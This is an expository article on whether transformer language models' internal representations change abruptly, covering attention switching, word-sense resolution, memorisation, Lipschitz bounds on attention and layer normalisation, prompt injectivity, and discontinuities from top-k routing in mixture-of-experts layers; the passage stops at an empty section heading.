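# Abrupt changes in the internal representations of language models: attention switching, word senses and memorised text

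## What counts as a jump in a model's representations

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. It converts the text into vectors (ordered lists of numbers), passes those vectors through a stack of layers, and turns the result into a probability for every possible next piece of text. A representation is the model's vector for one piece of text at a given layer. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside such models, measure distances between representations, draw straight lines between them, and add vectors to them to change a model's behaviour.

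Much of this work assumes that a slightly different input gives a slightly different representation, and that the representations lie on a smooth manifold. A manifold is a set that looks like flat space of the same dimension around every point, as the Earth's surface does to someone standing on it. Either assumption could fail. A small change of wording might switch a model's attention from one word to another, change which meaning it gives an ambiguous word, or turn the text into a passage the model has memorised. Whether any of these is a jump depends on the definition, and people use the word in several ways.

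### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that repeat a few simple parts many times. In *A Type Theory of Sense*, Poernomo (2026) gave a language model the sentence "We met them near the bank, just before sunset" because "bank" could mean a riverside or a financial institution. A tokenizer first cuts the sentence into tokens, about one per word and one per punctuation mark. The model's vocabulary might contain 50,000 tokens, and a table stores one vector, called an embedding, for each. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, an embedding has 768 numbers. "Bank" gets the same embedding whether the text is about rivers or loans. GPT-2 then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

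After the embedding step, the model keeps one running vector per position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far. Each layer adds to the stream twice, first through its attention heads and then through its MLP block.

An attention head copies information between positions. At "bank" it computes a score for "bank" itself and for each earlier token. Later tokens such as "sunset" are out of reach, because the model works from left to right. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to one. Suppose "near" scores 3, "met" scores 1 and the other four tokens score 0. Then "near" gets about 75% of the weight, "met" 10%, and the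 others just under 4% each. The head averages vectors from those positions in those proportions and adds the result, after one more matrix multiplication, to the stream at "bank". With all the heads of a layer together, the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ becomes

$$x_i + \sum_{h} W_O^{h} \sum_{j \le i} A^{h}_{ij}\, W_V^{h}\, x_j ,$$

where $A^{h}_{ij}$ is the weight that head $h$ puts on position $j$, and $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$ are matrices of learned numbers.

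The MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, typically making it four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and uses a second matrix to return the vector to its original length. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU is continuous, so its output never jumps, but its graph has a corner at zero, so it is not smooth there in the mathematical sense. After the last layer, a final matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and another softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

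### Three claims about where representations jump

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) proposes that all the representations a model can produce at a given layer lie on a smooth, compact, connected manifold. Section 15.1 discusses how this hypothesis might fail and lists three sources of abrupt change.

One kind of jump, which Mabrok calls "attention head switching", occurs when a small change in the input makes a different attention head dominate, and the representation "can jump discontinuously". Another is "polysemy resolution". A polysemous word has several related senses (the two meanings of "bank" are unrelated, so it is strictly a homonym). Mabrok suggests that when context settles the sense, the representation may move rapidly between distant regions, and the manifold may have a fold or a cusp there. Under the heading "grokking and memorization", Mabrok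 also suggests that memorised training examples may lie off the manifold, in isolated clusters or "spikes".

The paper lists these mechanisms but doesn't test them. Mabrok ran passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through six models of between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and kept about 1,800 vectors per layer. Mabrok used these vectors to estimate how many dimensions they effectively fill, how strongly the cloud of points curves, and how often the two best-scoring next tokens nearly tie, and to draw two-dimensional maps of the cloud. No experiment changes an input slightly and tracks an attention head's weights, compares the senses of a word, or compares memorised passages with new ones. Mabrok nonetheless concludes that the work has "identified concrete failure modes", although it only proposed them.

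The experiments can't count as evidence against the three claims either. Mabrok found very low curvature, on the order of $10^{-5}$, and takes this as a sign of smoothness. But Mabrok also assumes, without proof, that the abrupt points form a set of measure zero, which is so thin that a random sample would almost surely miss it. We should therefore not expect a survey of 1,800 ordinary token positions to include an abrupt point.

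Definition 7.1 of the same paper also creates a tension within the theory, because it makes each layer's map a diffeomorphism (a smooth map with a smooth inverse), and a map that jumps cannot be one. Mabrok responds that the framework describes the generic structure of the space and that the abrupt points are exceptions. This leaves open how common or consequential the exceptions are.

### Heads add up

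A standard transformer runs every attention head independently and sums their outputs at every position, which is the sum over $h$ in the formula above. Elhage and colleagues show that this is algebraically the same as the usual description of an attention layer, in which the model stacks the heads' outputs and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Mabrok traces head switching to "the argmax operation over attention heads". An argmax picks the candidate with the highest value and discards the rest, which could produce jumps, but a standard transformer has no such step.

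Some unusual designs do select heads. *MoH* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same sum and adds a router, a small component that scores the heads for each token and keeps only the top few. *Mixture of Attention Heads* (2022) describes an earlier design of this kind. If two heads tie for the last available place, an arbitrarily small nudge can replace one with the other, and the layer's output then jumps by the difference between their contributions. Such designs aren't limited to toy models. Jin and colleagues converted LLaMA3-8B, which has eight billion parameters, into a version that uses 75% of its heads. But Mabrok's experiments use GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, which have no such router.

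For ordinary transformers, "head switching" has two possible meanings. One head may move most of its weight from one token to another, which is an attention switch, or a different head may come to supply the largest term in the sum. Neither requires a break in the output. Analysts assign the label "the head with the largest contribution" afterwards, and it passes from one head to another at the point where their contributions are equal, even if the sum changes smoothly there. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves that putting a threshold on a smoothly varying quantity can make the reported result look discontinuous, even though the quantity itself has no break.

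An attention switch shows the difference between a discontinuity and a steep transition. Suppose a head divides its weight between two tokens, and the first outscores the second by $d$. Softmax gives the first token the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} .$$

Suppose also that the head is very sensitive, so that moving the input a distance $s$ in some direction changes $d$ by $100s$. Moving from $s=-0.05$ to $s=0.05$ takes $d$ from $-5$ to $5$, and the weight on the first token climbs from 0.7% to 99.3%. This transition is steep but continuous, although it looks like a jump on a coarse plot. If the move is a thousand times smaller, the weight only goes from 49.875% to 50.125%, and we can make the change as small as we like by shrinking the move further. With an argmax in place of the softmax, the weight would be discontinuous, going from 0 to 100% however small the move across $s=0$. The Lipschitz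 constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over a region, measures how steep a continuous function gets, and mathematicians have proved bounds on it for transformers.

A standard language model does contain one true selection, at the very end. If a program always prints the most probable next token, that choice is an argmax over the vocabulary, and it flips when two tokens tie. Near-ties are common in Mabrok's six models, where the two highest scores were within 0.5 of each other at roughly 40 to 51% of positions. At those positions, the top token was at most about 1.65 times as probable as the runner-up. A nudge that changes the printed word is therefore weak evidence of a jump in the underlying representations, because the vector may have barely moved when it crossed the boundary between two tokens.

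### The map and the set

A model's layers define a map from inputs to representations. Whether this map jumps and whether the set of all representations forms a smooth manifold are independent questions, though people often treat a jump in the map and a defect in the set as the same discovery. Curves in the plane are enough to show that either can occur without the other.

A smooth map can trace out a curve with a sharp point. The map that sends each number $t$ to $(t^2, t^3)$ is infinitely differentiable, because both coordinates are polynomials. Its image is the curve $y^2 = x^3$, which has a cusp at the origin, where two branches coming from the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below, meet in a sharp point. The velocity $(2t, 3t^2)$ shrinks to zero at $t=0$, so a point travelling along the curve can stop and turn round there without any abrupt change in its motion.

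The image of a smooth map can fail to look like a line near some point even if the map's velocity is never zero. The map $t \mapsto (t^2-1,\ t^3-t)$ is an example. It passes through the origin at both $t=-1$ and $t=1$, so its image crosses itself there. Four arms meet at the crossing, so no neighbourhood of the origin in the image looks like a line. In a language model, the analogue would be two quite different contexts that lead to the same vector.

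For the opposite case, consider a map that shifts the stretch of the number line from 0 to 1 up by 1, shifts the stretch from 1 to 2 down by 1, and leaves every other point in place. Exactly one point is mapped to each point on the line, so the image is the whole straight line, but the map jumps at 0, 1 and 2. Someone who saw only the image could not detect these jumps.

Of Mabrok's three claims, the one about head switching concerns the map, the one about memorised clusters concerns the set, and the one about polysemy resolution mixes the two. A "rapid transition" describes the map and needs only steepness, while a fold or cusp describes the set. The cusp above came from a map with no rapid transition. The statistical tests in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) also concern a set, so a rejection there has no bearing on whether the layers are continuous. Poernomo, who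 builds a formal theory of meaning on those tests, similarly warns that the smoothness of a manifold, the uniqueness of a text's continuation and the connectedness of a sample of continuations are separate properties, and that "none follows from the others".

A continuous map can produce isolated clusters of representations, because texts are separate inputs with nothing halfway between one sentence and another. Isolated clusters would prove a jump only if the inputs formed a connected set, which a continuous map cannot split into pieces.

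How separate the groups look also depends on the distance cutoff used to form them. Poernomo had GPT-3.5 continue the "bank" sentence and used a second model to turn four of the continuations into vectors. Two continuations were about a financial bank and two were about a riverside. On Poernomo's distance measure, the financial pair was 0.585 apart, the riverside pair was 0.455 apart, and the mixed pairs were between 0.652 and 0.720 apart. Linking every pair closer than 0.60 gives two groups, one for each meaning. A cutoff of 0.40 gives four groups, and a cutoff of 0.70 gives one.

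A model with a limited context length accepts only finitely many token sequences, so each layer can produce only finitely many vectors. A smooth curve can always pass through finitely many points if there is no limit on how sharply it bends. The hypothesis that representations lie on a manifold therefore rules something out only if it limits how sharply the manifold can bend. Useful tests check whether the points fit a gently curved manifold, and treat a point as irregular if its neighbourhood does not.

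### What makes a change small

Continuity concerns what happens to the output as the change in the input shrinks towards zero, but a change to text can't be made arbitrarily small. Replacing "bank" with "bench" moves the first vector at that position a fixed distance, from one row of the embedding table to another, with no row in between. If the representation ten layers up then changes enormously, the ratio of output change to input change is large, which may be useful to know. But it isn't evidence of a discontinuity, because nobody can make half the edit and check whether the effect halves.

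The change from "9" to "10" is small in quantity but large in form, because it adds a digit. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) finds that the embeddings already separate the two numbers for this reason, and that the gap grows through the layers. The effect appears in a Llama model even when the number of tokens stays the same, so the extra character is enough to produce it. The paper calls this a discontinuity in embedding space, but in the terms used here it is a finite step between two isolated points.

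Sometimes a small edit to the input should change the output a lot. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) uses addition with carries as its example. 4999 + 5000 is 9999, but 4999 + 5001 is 10000, so changing one digit of the input changes every digit of the output. A position carries a one whenever its two digits and the incoming carry add up to ten or more, so the output of any system that adds correctly has to change sharply at that threshold. The survey treats this as a difficulty for transformers, which have to approximate a function that is flat almost everywhere and changes abruptly at the carries.

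Researchers who want to test very small changes edit the vectors directly. They add a vector of length $\varepsilon$ to the residual stream at some layer, run the remaining layers, and repeat, halving $\varepsilon$ each time. If the effect on the output shrinks towards zero, the transition is continuous at every scale they have examined. If the effect levels off at some fixed size, the transition may be a discontinuity. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the halving has to stop somewhere. A continuous transition narrower than the last step would look exactly like a jump, and only a proof about the idealised function can rule that out.

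But a nudged vector may be one that no text would produce, and so may most points on a straight line between two representations. A jump at such a point is a real property of the network, but it may be irrelevant to how the network handles language. Whether a change counts as a jump also depends on how distance is measured. Mabrok points out that two representations can be close together in ordinary distance and still give very different next-token probabilities.

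### Changes across layers and during training

Researchers also use "jump" to mean a large change from one layer to the next for the same text, rather than a difference between two inputs. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) measures this change as the angle between the vector that enters a layer and the vector that leaves it. A layer can make a large change for every input and still treat neighbouring inputs almost identically.

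Grokking is the more common source of confusion, since Mabrok's own heading pairs it with memorisation. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on tables of arithmetic-like operations. Some of the networks fit the training examples perfectly while doing no better than chance on the rest. Long afterwards, their performance on the unseen examples rose to perfect. Grokking is a difference between a network at one training step and the same network at a later step, after its weights have changed, so it involves two different functions. That difference doesn't determine whether either function is continuous in its input.

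Even changes during training can be less sudden than they look. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm that small transformers learn for modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face). The network turns each number into a rotation about a circle and combines the rotations. Nanda and colleagues could then track this mechanism through training. It grew gradually during the long stretch when test accuracy hardly moved, and they divide the process into three continuous phases of memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup.

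In contrast to findings of gradual change, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports a reorganisation between roughly training steps 230 and 250 in all five runs of a small model. Over those steps, the average length of the model's correctly spelled words rose from roughly 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The paper's evidence for an abrupt internal restructuring is indirect, because the several measures that shift together all describe the generated text.

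In larger-scale training, *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found delayed improvements on particular groups of data, but no single moment at which a language model generalises on all its data. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters and tested them on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For five grammatical phenomena, the models reached 80% accuracy sooner on examples whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text than on the others. The researchers saved each model every 100 steps, so their curves cannot show changes that happened faster than that.

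None of this supports the idea that memorised text forms separate clusters in a finished model. If anything, grokking is evidence against it, because training removes the memorising components in the cleanup phase that Nanda and colleagues describe. A network that has finished grokking should therefore contain less memorised material. Evidence for memorised clusters would have to come from models that have finished training and from text they can demonstrably reproduce.

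## Proofs about how smooth a transformer is

An attention switch is continuous because softmax changes the attention weights gradually. The rest of a standard transformer is also continuous, which we can show by checking each operation in turn.

### Each operation is continuous

Fix the model's weights and the number of tokens, and let the embeddings vary freely. In GPT-2, every attention or MLP block starts with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by roughly their standard deviation. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, write it as

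$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(y) = \frac{y - \mathrm{mean}(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(y) + \varepsilon}} ,$$

where $\sigma^2(y)$ is the variance of the entries and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. As long as $\varepsilon$ is positive, the denominator can't reach zero, so the function is continuous.

The attention head then multiplies the normalised vectors by matrices and takes dot products to get its scores. These steps use only addition and multiplication, which are continuous. Softmax is also continuous, because it divides by a sum of exponentials, which is never zero. The rest of the layer consists of more additions and multiplications, plus the nonlinear function inside the MLP block, called the activation function. The common activation functions are all continuous.

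A chain of continuous functions is continuous. Suppose we want the final vector to move by less than 0.01. The last block's output will stay within that limit if its input moves by less than some positive amount. That input is the output of the block before, which will stay within its own limit if its input moves by less than another positive amount. Repeating this step back to the embeddings gives a positive limit on how far they can move. The same argument works for any positive limit on the final vector.

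Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove the stronger result that, in models with suitable activation functions, such as the GELU used in GPT-2, the final vector is a real-analytic function of the embeddings and weights together. A function is real-analytic if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series (a polynomial with infinitely many terms). Polynomials and exponentials are analytic, and so is the reciprocal square root in layer normalisation when $\varepsilon$ is positive. Sums, products, quotients and compositions of analytic functions are also analytic, provided no denominator is zero.

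An analytic function has no jumps or corners. It also can't be exactly constant in one region and vary elsewhere, because its power series inside the region would fix its value everywhere. In a model like GPT-2, the stable regions that researchers find when they interpolate between activations can therefore be nearly flat but not exactly flat. An analytic function can still be arbitrarily steep, like the softmax weight that climbed from 0.7% to 99.3% in the earlier example.

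ReLU isn't analytic because it has a corner at zero. OPT, one of the model families in Mabrok's experiments, uses ReLU, so its layers have corners but no jumps. ReLU also never increases the distance between two inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) includes this property in its survey of activation functions.

### Layer normalisation and rounding

Of all these operations, layer normalisation comes closest to a jump. Take a vector with two entries, $\delta$ and $-\delta$. Its mean is zero and its variance is $\delta^2$, so the first entry becomes

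$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\delta^2+\varepsilon}} .$$

With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, a common setting, moving $\delta$ from $-0.01$ to $0.01$ takes this entry from about $-0.95$ to $0.95$. Around $\delta=0$, the entry changes 316 times as fast as $\delta$. With $\varepsilon=0$, the entry would be discontinuous, equal to $-1$ for every negative $\delta$ and $1$ for every positive $\delta$, and undefined at zero.

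Hahn and Rofin trace the amplification to the factor $1/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$. This factor is large only when a vector's entries are nearly equal, and it can't exceed $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. When the entries vary widely, the factor is small and normalisation shrinks differences. But a model applies normalisation many times, so in the worst case the amplifications multiply.

These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but real models round their numbers. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many models use, consecutive numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so the output of any function computed in this format can change only in steps. Repeating the calculation at higher precision shrinks these steps, but it would not shrink a jump in the underlying function.

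### Different prompts produce different vectors

Nikolaou and colleagues use analyticity to prove that the map from prompts to vectors at the last token is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts produce different vectors.

The proof uses the squared distance between two prompts' vectors, which is an analytic function of the model's weights. This distance is therefore either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set of measure zero. A single choice of weights that gives the prompts different vectors rules out the first possibility. If the prompts differ in their last token, we can choose weights that pass that token's embedding through unchanged. If they differ earlier, we can choose weights that make an attention head at the last position attend almost entirely to the first token where they differ, and copy it.

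Standard methods draw a model's initial weights from a continuous distribution, so the weights have zero probability of starting in a set of measure zero. Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, doesn't move the weights into that set in any finite number of steps, provided the step sizes are between 0 and 1. With probability one, a trained model therefore gives a different vector to each prompt it can accept. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the result from these vectors to the model's next-token probabilities.

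The theorem only excludes exact equality, so the vectors of two prompts could still be a billionth apart. To see how close vectors get in practice, Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts through several models and compared about 5 billion pairs. They counted any distance below $10^{-6}$ as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest vectors were 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart halfway through, and 0.620 apart at the end. In Phi-4-mini-instruct, a small Microsoft model, the distances were 0.014, 1.336 and 9.020.

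They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each one. In GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, this gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. Rounding the weights to four or eight bits didn't cause collisions either, and it increased the smallest distance at the final layer in all three models in that comparison. Raw distances also grow if all the vectors get longer, so the increase with depth doesn't by itself show that later layers separate prompts better in relative terms.

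The gaps are still large enough to recover text from. An algorithm called SIPIT takes the vectors at every position of a layer and, one position at a time, tries tokens until one reproduces the observed vector. In GPT-2 Small, it exactly recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long. It tolerates noise smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates. That distance varies between prompts, and the proof gives no lower limit for it.

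Injectivity does not determine whether a map jumps. The earlier map that swapped two stretches of the number line is injective but jumps. The result does rule out exact self-crossings in the set of last-token vectors, but two distant parts of the set could still pass so close together that no statistical test could distinguish this from a crossing.

### How steep attention can be

Written as a formula, the Lipschitz constant is

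$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_{x\neq x'}\frac{\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert} .$$

If a function's Lipschitz constant is 5, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.5. Some continuous functions have no finite Lipschitz constant. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) gives the example of $\sqrt{|x|}$. Moving from 0 to 0.0001 changes the output by 0.01, a ratio of 100, and smaller moves from 0 give larger ratios without limit. Researchers also use a local Lipschitz constant, which describes the steepest response to very small changes around one input.

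Kim and colleagues proved that ordinary dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. A simple case has one number per token instead of a vector. Suppose the three tokens have the values 0, $c$ and $-c$, and the score for a pair of tokens is the product of their values. At the first token every score is zero, so the head weights the three tokens equally and outputs zero. If we now nudge the first token's value from 0 to a small number $t$, its scores with the other two become $tc$ and $-tc$, and weight shifts from one to the other. A larger $c$ makes the weight shift faster and also puts the two values further apart. At $t=0$, the output's rate of change is

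$$\frac{1}{3}+\frac{2c^2}{3} ,$$

which is 1 for $c=1$, 67 for $c=10$ and 6,667 for $c=100$. Since $c$ can be any size, there is no ceiling.

Inside a transformer there is a ceiling, because layer normalisation limits the size of the vectors before attention receives them. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, derived a bound for this situation. Suppose the input has $n$ vectors, none longer than $R$. For a single head that only looks at the current and earlier tokens, as in GPT-2, they proved

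$$\mathrm{Lip}\le \sqrt{3}\,\lVert V\rVert\,\sqrt{\lVert A\rVert^2R^4(n+1)+n} .$$

Here $V$ is the matrix that transforms the vectors the head copies, $A$ is the matrix that produces its scores, and double bars around a matrix denote the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. With everything else fixed, the bound grows as the square root of the sequence length.

This growth can occur even when no single output moves further than the input did. Castin and colleagues measure the change across the whole sequence by adding up the squared changes at all positions and taking the square root. If all $n$ positions attend entirely to the same token, and the head copies that token's vector unchanged, moving the vector by a distance $\delta$ moves each of the $n$ outputs by $\delta$, so the total change is $\sqrt{n}\,\delta$.

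The square-root rate is a worst case. For attention in which every position can attend to every other, Castin and colleagues constructed inputs that reach this rate over a range of sequence lengths that covers all practical uses. But if all the vectors in a sequence are identical and the head copies them unchanged, the local Lipschitz constant is 1 at any length.

Castin and colleagues measured the local Lipschitz constant of attention layers on real text, using passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news articles. The constant grew roughly as the fourth root of the passage length in BERT, a 2018 Google model, and in GPT-2 with random weights. At this rate, going from 2 to 100 tokens multiplies the constant by about 2.7, compared with 7.1 at the square-root rate.

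In trained GPT-2, by contrast, the constant could grow faster than the square root of the text's length. Castin and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between the length of the text and the size of the normalised vectors. This doesn't contradict their theorem, which holds the size limit $R$ fixed, but it does mean that the fourth-root result shouldn't be treated as a general law for language models, particularly since most interpretability experiments use models like GPT-2.

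A bound that uses only the sizes of matrices and vectors doesn't depend on whether a head puts nearly all its weight on one token or splits it between two. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) adds a term for how strongly the attention weights respond to a change in the scores. When a head divides its weight between two tokens in the proportions $w$ and $1-w$, this term equals $2w(1-w)$. It is 0.5 for an even split, 0.18 for a split of 90 to 10, and about 0.02 for a split of 99 to 1. The attention weights are therefore most responsive halfway through a switch from one token to another, and much less responsive once the switch is complete. The term is also small when a head spreads its weight evenly over many tokens.

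Softmax on its own has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, although many earlier papers used 1. In tests on vision transformers, the bound from Yudin and colleagues was tighter than the one from Castin and colleagues, even though its worst case grows faster with sequence length. We don't yet know whether this advantage carries over to text.

Getting a useful number for a whole model is much harder. As Luo and colleagues explain, the Lipschitz constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their constants. A block that adds its output to its input has a constant of at most 1 plus that of the function it applies. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with two such additions each. Even if every function it applied had a constant of only 1, the product would be $2^{24}$, or nearly 17 million. For the model to amplify a perturbation by close to that much, the perturbation would have to point in the worst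 direction at every layer. The product is therefore a valid upper limit but a poor guide to how a model behaves on ordinary text.

### Why one token matters less in a long input

Softmax can also make a model too insensitive. If all of a head's scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, no token in an input of $n$ tokens can receive more than $e^{2B}/n$ of the attention weight. With $B=2$, this limit is about 5.5% for 1,000 tokens and 0.055% for 100,000.

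As Hahn and Rofin recount, Hahn used this kind of argument in 2020 to show that certain transformers can't compute PARITY on inputs of every length. PARITY asks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones, so flipping any bit changes the answer. In a transformer without layer normalisation, where every position can attend to the whole input, flipping one bit changes the output at any other position by at most a constant divided by the string's length $n$, so the outputs for "even" and "odd" must get closer together as the string gets longer.

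The constant $e^{2B}$ can be very large, however. If scores can reach 10 in either direction, it is about 485 million, and the limit on a token's weight rules out nothing for inputs with fewer tokens than that. The limit also makes some easy tasks look hard, such as reporting the first bit of the input. A model doing this must be very sensitive to that bit, yet transformers learn the task well. Layer normalisation can also undo the limit. Hahn and Rofin cite a 2022 construction by Chiang and Cholak that computes PARITY by letting $\varepsilon$ shrink towards zero, which brings normalisation close to the jump in the two-entry example. Chiang and Cholak couldn't find such a solution through ordinary training.

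Hahn and Rofin therefore asked which functions transformers can learn through training. For each function, they considered how many single-bit flips change the answer, averaged over all strings of $n$ bits. This average is $n$ for PARITY, about $\sqrt{n}$ for MAJORITY (whether more than half the bits are ones), and 1 for reporting the first bit. They proved that a transformer computing a function with a high average needs large weights or strong amplification in layer normalisation. If the weights stay fixed, PARITY requires more amplification as the input gets longer.

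They also proved that when a transformer computes a function as sensitive as PARITY, even tiny random changes to its weights substantially change its predictions on long inputs. Training therefore has to find weights within an extremely narrow range. In their experiments, this range became narrower as they trained on longer PARITY strings, but it didn't change significantly for MAJORITY. The theory covers strings of bits rather than English, but it gives a reason to expect trained models to be much less steep than their architecture allows.

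Hahn's limit doesn't carry over directly to models that read from left to right. The second token can only attend to the first token and itself, so changing the first token can have a large effect on the second token's representation, which later positions can attend to. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, nevertheless proved that for any tolerance $\epsilon$ on the next-token probabilities, there is a fraction $\delta$ such that changing at most that fraction of the tokens keeps the probabilities within the tolerance. The original and changed prompts must have the same length and the same last token, and the same $\delta$ works for every length.

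"Continuity" in the paper's title refers to this result, which differs from continuity in the embeddings. Replacing a token can move its embedding a long way, but it counts as a small change here because it affects a small share of the text. The theorem requires a fixed bound on the vectors that encode token positions, and $\varepsilon>0$ in layer normalisation.

One consequence is that no single model of this kind can learn every repeating pattern, because learning some patterns prevents it from learning others. For example, a model that predicts an endless string of zeros with a fixed margin of confidence will fail if a 1 replaces the 0 at regular but very distant places, such as every thousandth or every millionth. If the ones are rare enough, the model's probabilities stay so close to those for the plain zeros that it predicts 0 even where the next digit is 1.

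The theorem doesn't give a value for $\delta$, so Pasten and colleagues tested whether the effect appears at ordinary input lengths. They gave several models 190 zeros to continue, then made 100 altered versions of this input for each number of changed zeros. Changing one zero never altered the predicted token in any model. With nine changes, most models still always predicted zero. Changes near the end of the input had the largest effect, and changes near the beginning had almost none.

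They then replaced softmax with scalable softmax, which multiplies the scores by $s\log n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $s$ is a constant. Suppose one token outscores all the others by 3. Ordinary softmax gives it 17% of the weight among 100 tokens and 0.2% among 10,000. With $s=0.5$, scalable softmax gives it 91% and 99%. The theorem doesn't cover scalable softmax, because the multiplier grows without limit as $n$ increases. The altered strings changed the models' predictions noticeably more often after the swap. The paper doesn't mention retraining the models, though, so some of the extra sensitivity may come from running them with scores on a scale they weren't trained on.

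In a second experiment, closer to normal use, Pasten and colleagues took 100 Python functions and made a copy of each with one token changed to create a syntax error. They asked models whether the code would compile. Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct responded to the error in 21% of cases, and Microsoft's phi-4 gave the same answer to both versions every time. This fits the theorem, but a model that can't recognise syntax errors would behave the same way, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations without a value for $\delta$.

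### Where true discontinuities occur

All the proofs so far assume that a model uses every part of the network for every token. Many recent large models don't. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. The layer runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores, which saves computation. Its output is

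$$y(x)=\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top } k} g_e(x)\,E_e(x) ,$$

where $E_e(x)$ is the output of expert $e$ and $g_e(x)$ is the weight that the router gives it. Each expert is continuous, and so are the router's scores. The selection of the top $k$ is not.

Suppose a layer has two experts and $k=1$, and its router turns scores into weights with a softmax before selecting an expert. When the scores tie, both weights are 0.5. If the first expert outputs $(4,0)$ for a token at this tie and the second outputs $(0,4)$, the layer returns about $(2,0)$ just on one side of the tie and about $(0,2)$ just on the other. These vectors are 2.83 apart, half the distance between the two experts' outputs. The gap remains however close the inputs on either side are to the tie, so the layer is discontinuous there.

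Some routers select experts first and then rescale the chosen weights to add up to one. The selected expert would then always have a weight of 1, and the layer would jump from $(4,0)$ to $(0,4)$, twice as far as without rescaling. In either design, the jump disappears if the two experts give the same output at the tie.

The jump tends to be smaller when a layer uses more experts, because it happens when two experts tie for the last available place. Suppose three experts have weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the layer uses two. The strongest expert is always used, so the output jumps by 0.2 times the difference between the outputs of the other two. In general, if the layer uses $k$ experts, the tied weight can't exceed $1/(k+1)$, since at least $k+1$ experts have a weight that large and all the weights add up to one. With eight active experts, the jump is at most a ninth of the difference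 between the outputs of the two tied experts, or an eighth if the router rescales the weights.

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), who introduced this kind of layer for large language models in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, acknowledged that keeping only the top $k$ experts creates discontinuities, but reported that these hadn't caused problems in practice. They were concerned with whether the models trained well, though, and a jump that doesn't disturb training could still mislead someone who assumes that nearby inputs have nearby representations.

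A router can avoid the jump if an expert's weight falls to zero before the expert drops out. For instance, it could subtract a fixed threshold from each score and use the ReLU of the result as the weight. The output would then have a corner where an expert switches off, but no jump. The number of active experts would vary from token to token, which makes the amount of computation less predictable. Using every expert for every token would also remove the jump, but it would give up the saving in computation.

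The same reasoning applies to the models that Jin and colleagues built, in which a router selects attention heads, and to sparse attention, in which a head attends only to some of the earlier tokens. If the head selects the $k$ tokens with the highest attention scores, two tokens that tie for last place each get at most $1/k$ of the weight. Replacing one with the other then moves the head's output by at most $1/k$ of the difference between the vectors it copies from them. But if a separate component that uses less compute makes the selection, its ranking may differ from the ranking by attention score. The token that drops out could then be one that had most of the head's weight, so the $1/k$ limit no longer applies.

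Ties in the router's scores occupy a set of measure zero, so a randomly chosen point in the embedding space almost never lies exactly on one. But ties typically form surfaces that separate the inputs using one expert from the inputs using another, and any continuous path from one side to the other has to cross the surface. Mabrok's assumption that abrupt points have measure zero could therefore hold in a mixture-of-experts model even if ordinary interpolations between representations met a jump at layer after layer. The proofs can't show how often small perturbations change the routing in practice, because that depends on how close the router's scores on real text are for the last expert it keeps and the first one it leaves out.

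## Attention that moves from one token to another

An attention switch in an ordinary head can be steep but is continuous, whereas a layer's output can jump when a router keeps only the top few experts. The steepness of the switch depends on how strongly the attention weights respond to differences in score and on how close the leading scores are.

### A head with two tokens

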